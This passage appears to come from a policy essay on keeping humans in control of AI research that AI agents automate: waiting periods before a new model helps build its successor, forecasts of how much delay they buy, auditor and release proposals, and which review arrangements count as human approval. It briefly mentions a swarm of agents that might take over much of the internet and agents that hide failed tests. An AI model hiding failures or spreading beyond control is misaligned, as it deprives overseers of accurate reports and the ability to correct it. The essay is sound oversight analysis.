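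In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second is the incident with the swarm of agents. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argues that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but that today's models are well worth studying. He thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

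Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites pressure from competitors and investors as the reason the wait is 14 days rather than the recommended 60 to 90. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

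The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This suggests that a delay can be useful, though moving staff probably mattered at least as much.

### How much time a wait would gain

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's very uncertain estimates of the median delay.

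| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

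Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because several models in a row would have to wait. They are still short because researchers can keep using the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly weaker than the one still waiting. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals would not gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

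A simpler calculation gives a higher figure for the 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that people can no longer stop the process after six more generations of models, and that no progress happens during the waits. The waits then total 6 × 14 = 84 days, which Häggström considers hopelessly inadequate. Even 84 days may be an overestimate, since the model gives only 37.

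Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, rejects the assumption that careful operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low. If he is right, even a long wait would do little good, because the company would use it for inadequate safety work. He does support Amodei's view that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

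The AI Futures Project also disagrees with Amodei about the alternatives. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible, fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and believes companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement.

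It also favours caps on the computing power used for AI research. A cap would affect the approval problem more directly than a wait. If a cap limited the example laboratory to the equivalent of two and a half machines running day and night, the loops would complete 720 experiments a day, as many as the reviewers can examine at ten minutes each.

### A wait does not examine any step

The example laboratory could run 42,000 experiments with its older agent during a 14-day wait, or 180,000 during a 60-day wait. Amodei's rule would not require anyone to look at them. After the wait, the new model could join the research without a person having approved any particular thing it did.

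The wait gives people time to study the model that will do the research, and reviewing experiments can't replace that study. A reviewer who knows that an agent tends to hide failed tests will read its changes differently. But waiting alone doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time this way.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Annawang, 2026) suggests that developers send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

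The rule would apply once a model was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a company couldn't avoid it with a series of small improvements. A limit on total gains protects a research loop against gradual drift in the same way. The company could keep training the model during the wait. Blocking that too would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

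In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes that users must have had access to a model for at least 90 days before it helps to build its successor (Patel, 2026). Many more people would then see how it behaves. However, Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models, and under this rule a model too dangerous to release could never help with the research. Some supporters of the red line would welcome that, but the rule would also tempt companies to release models before their safeguards were ready.

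### Karpathy's case for leaving the loop

Karpathy concludes that, at least where a computer can score the results, "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck". He had spent months tuning a training setup by hand, and one night of automated work found improvements he had missed. He also thinks researchers at the big laboratories trust their own intuition too much.

This is persuasive as a claim about finding improvements. If the only question is which of two versions scores better, a person who checks each result adds little but delay. But the red line exists because of other questions, such as whether a change would make a later model harder to control, which the score doesn't measure. Karpathy doubts that AI's gains will carry over smoothly to "softer" tasks, where results are hard to measure, and The Decoder quotes him as saying that such things are "worse". Judging whether a change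 is dangerous seems to be a task of this kind.

His advice is therefore compatible with bounded authorization and promotion approval, in which people set limits, let the loop run without intervening and then judge the results. It conflicts with approval of every experiment and with a waiting period, because both deliberately slow the loop.

### Which arrangements count as explicit human approval

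The answer depends on whether the Beijing clause requires a decision on each step or allows a person to approve a programme of work.

| Arrangement | If each step needs approval | If a programme can be approved |
|---|---|---|
| Review every experiment and slow the loop to match | Yes | Yes |
| Review every kept change | Only if a step means a kept change | Yes, if a person also approved the loop's limits |
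| Review every promotion | Only if a step means training a larger model | Yes, if a person also approved the loop's limits |
| Bounded authorization | No | Yes, if software enforces the limits and the approver understands them |
| Waiting period alone | No | No |
| Karpathy's loop with no limits | No | Doubtful, since the permission is open-ended |

If "step" is read strictly to mean an experiment, only the slow loop meets the requirement for human approval of each step. A laboratory that carefully reviews kept changes still lets 97% of its experiments run without human approval. It could define a step as a kept change, but then it would have to admit that the agent does most of its research without per-step approval.

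On the looser reading, bounded authorization combined with promotion approval is the strongest candidate for satisfying the clause. People explicitly approve both the search, including its limits, and any use of the results in a larger model. This arrangement also fits the clause's focus on new AI systems. The requirement of human "assistance" is easier to meet than it looks, because people write the instructions and choose the success measure.

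A waiting period fails on both readings because it doesn't require anyone to make a decision. It would come much closer if the law also required a named person to examine the test results at the end and decide whether the model may take part in research. That person would be explicitly approving the model as a researcher, but not any experiment it later ran.
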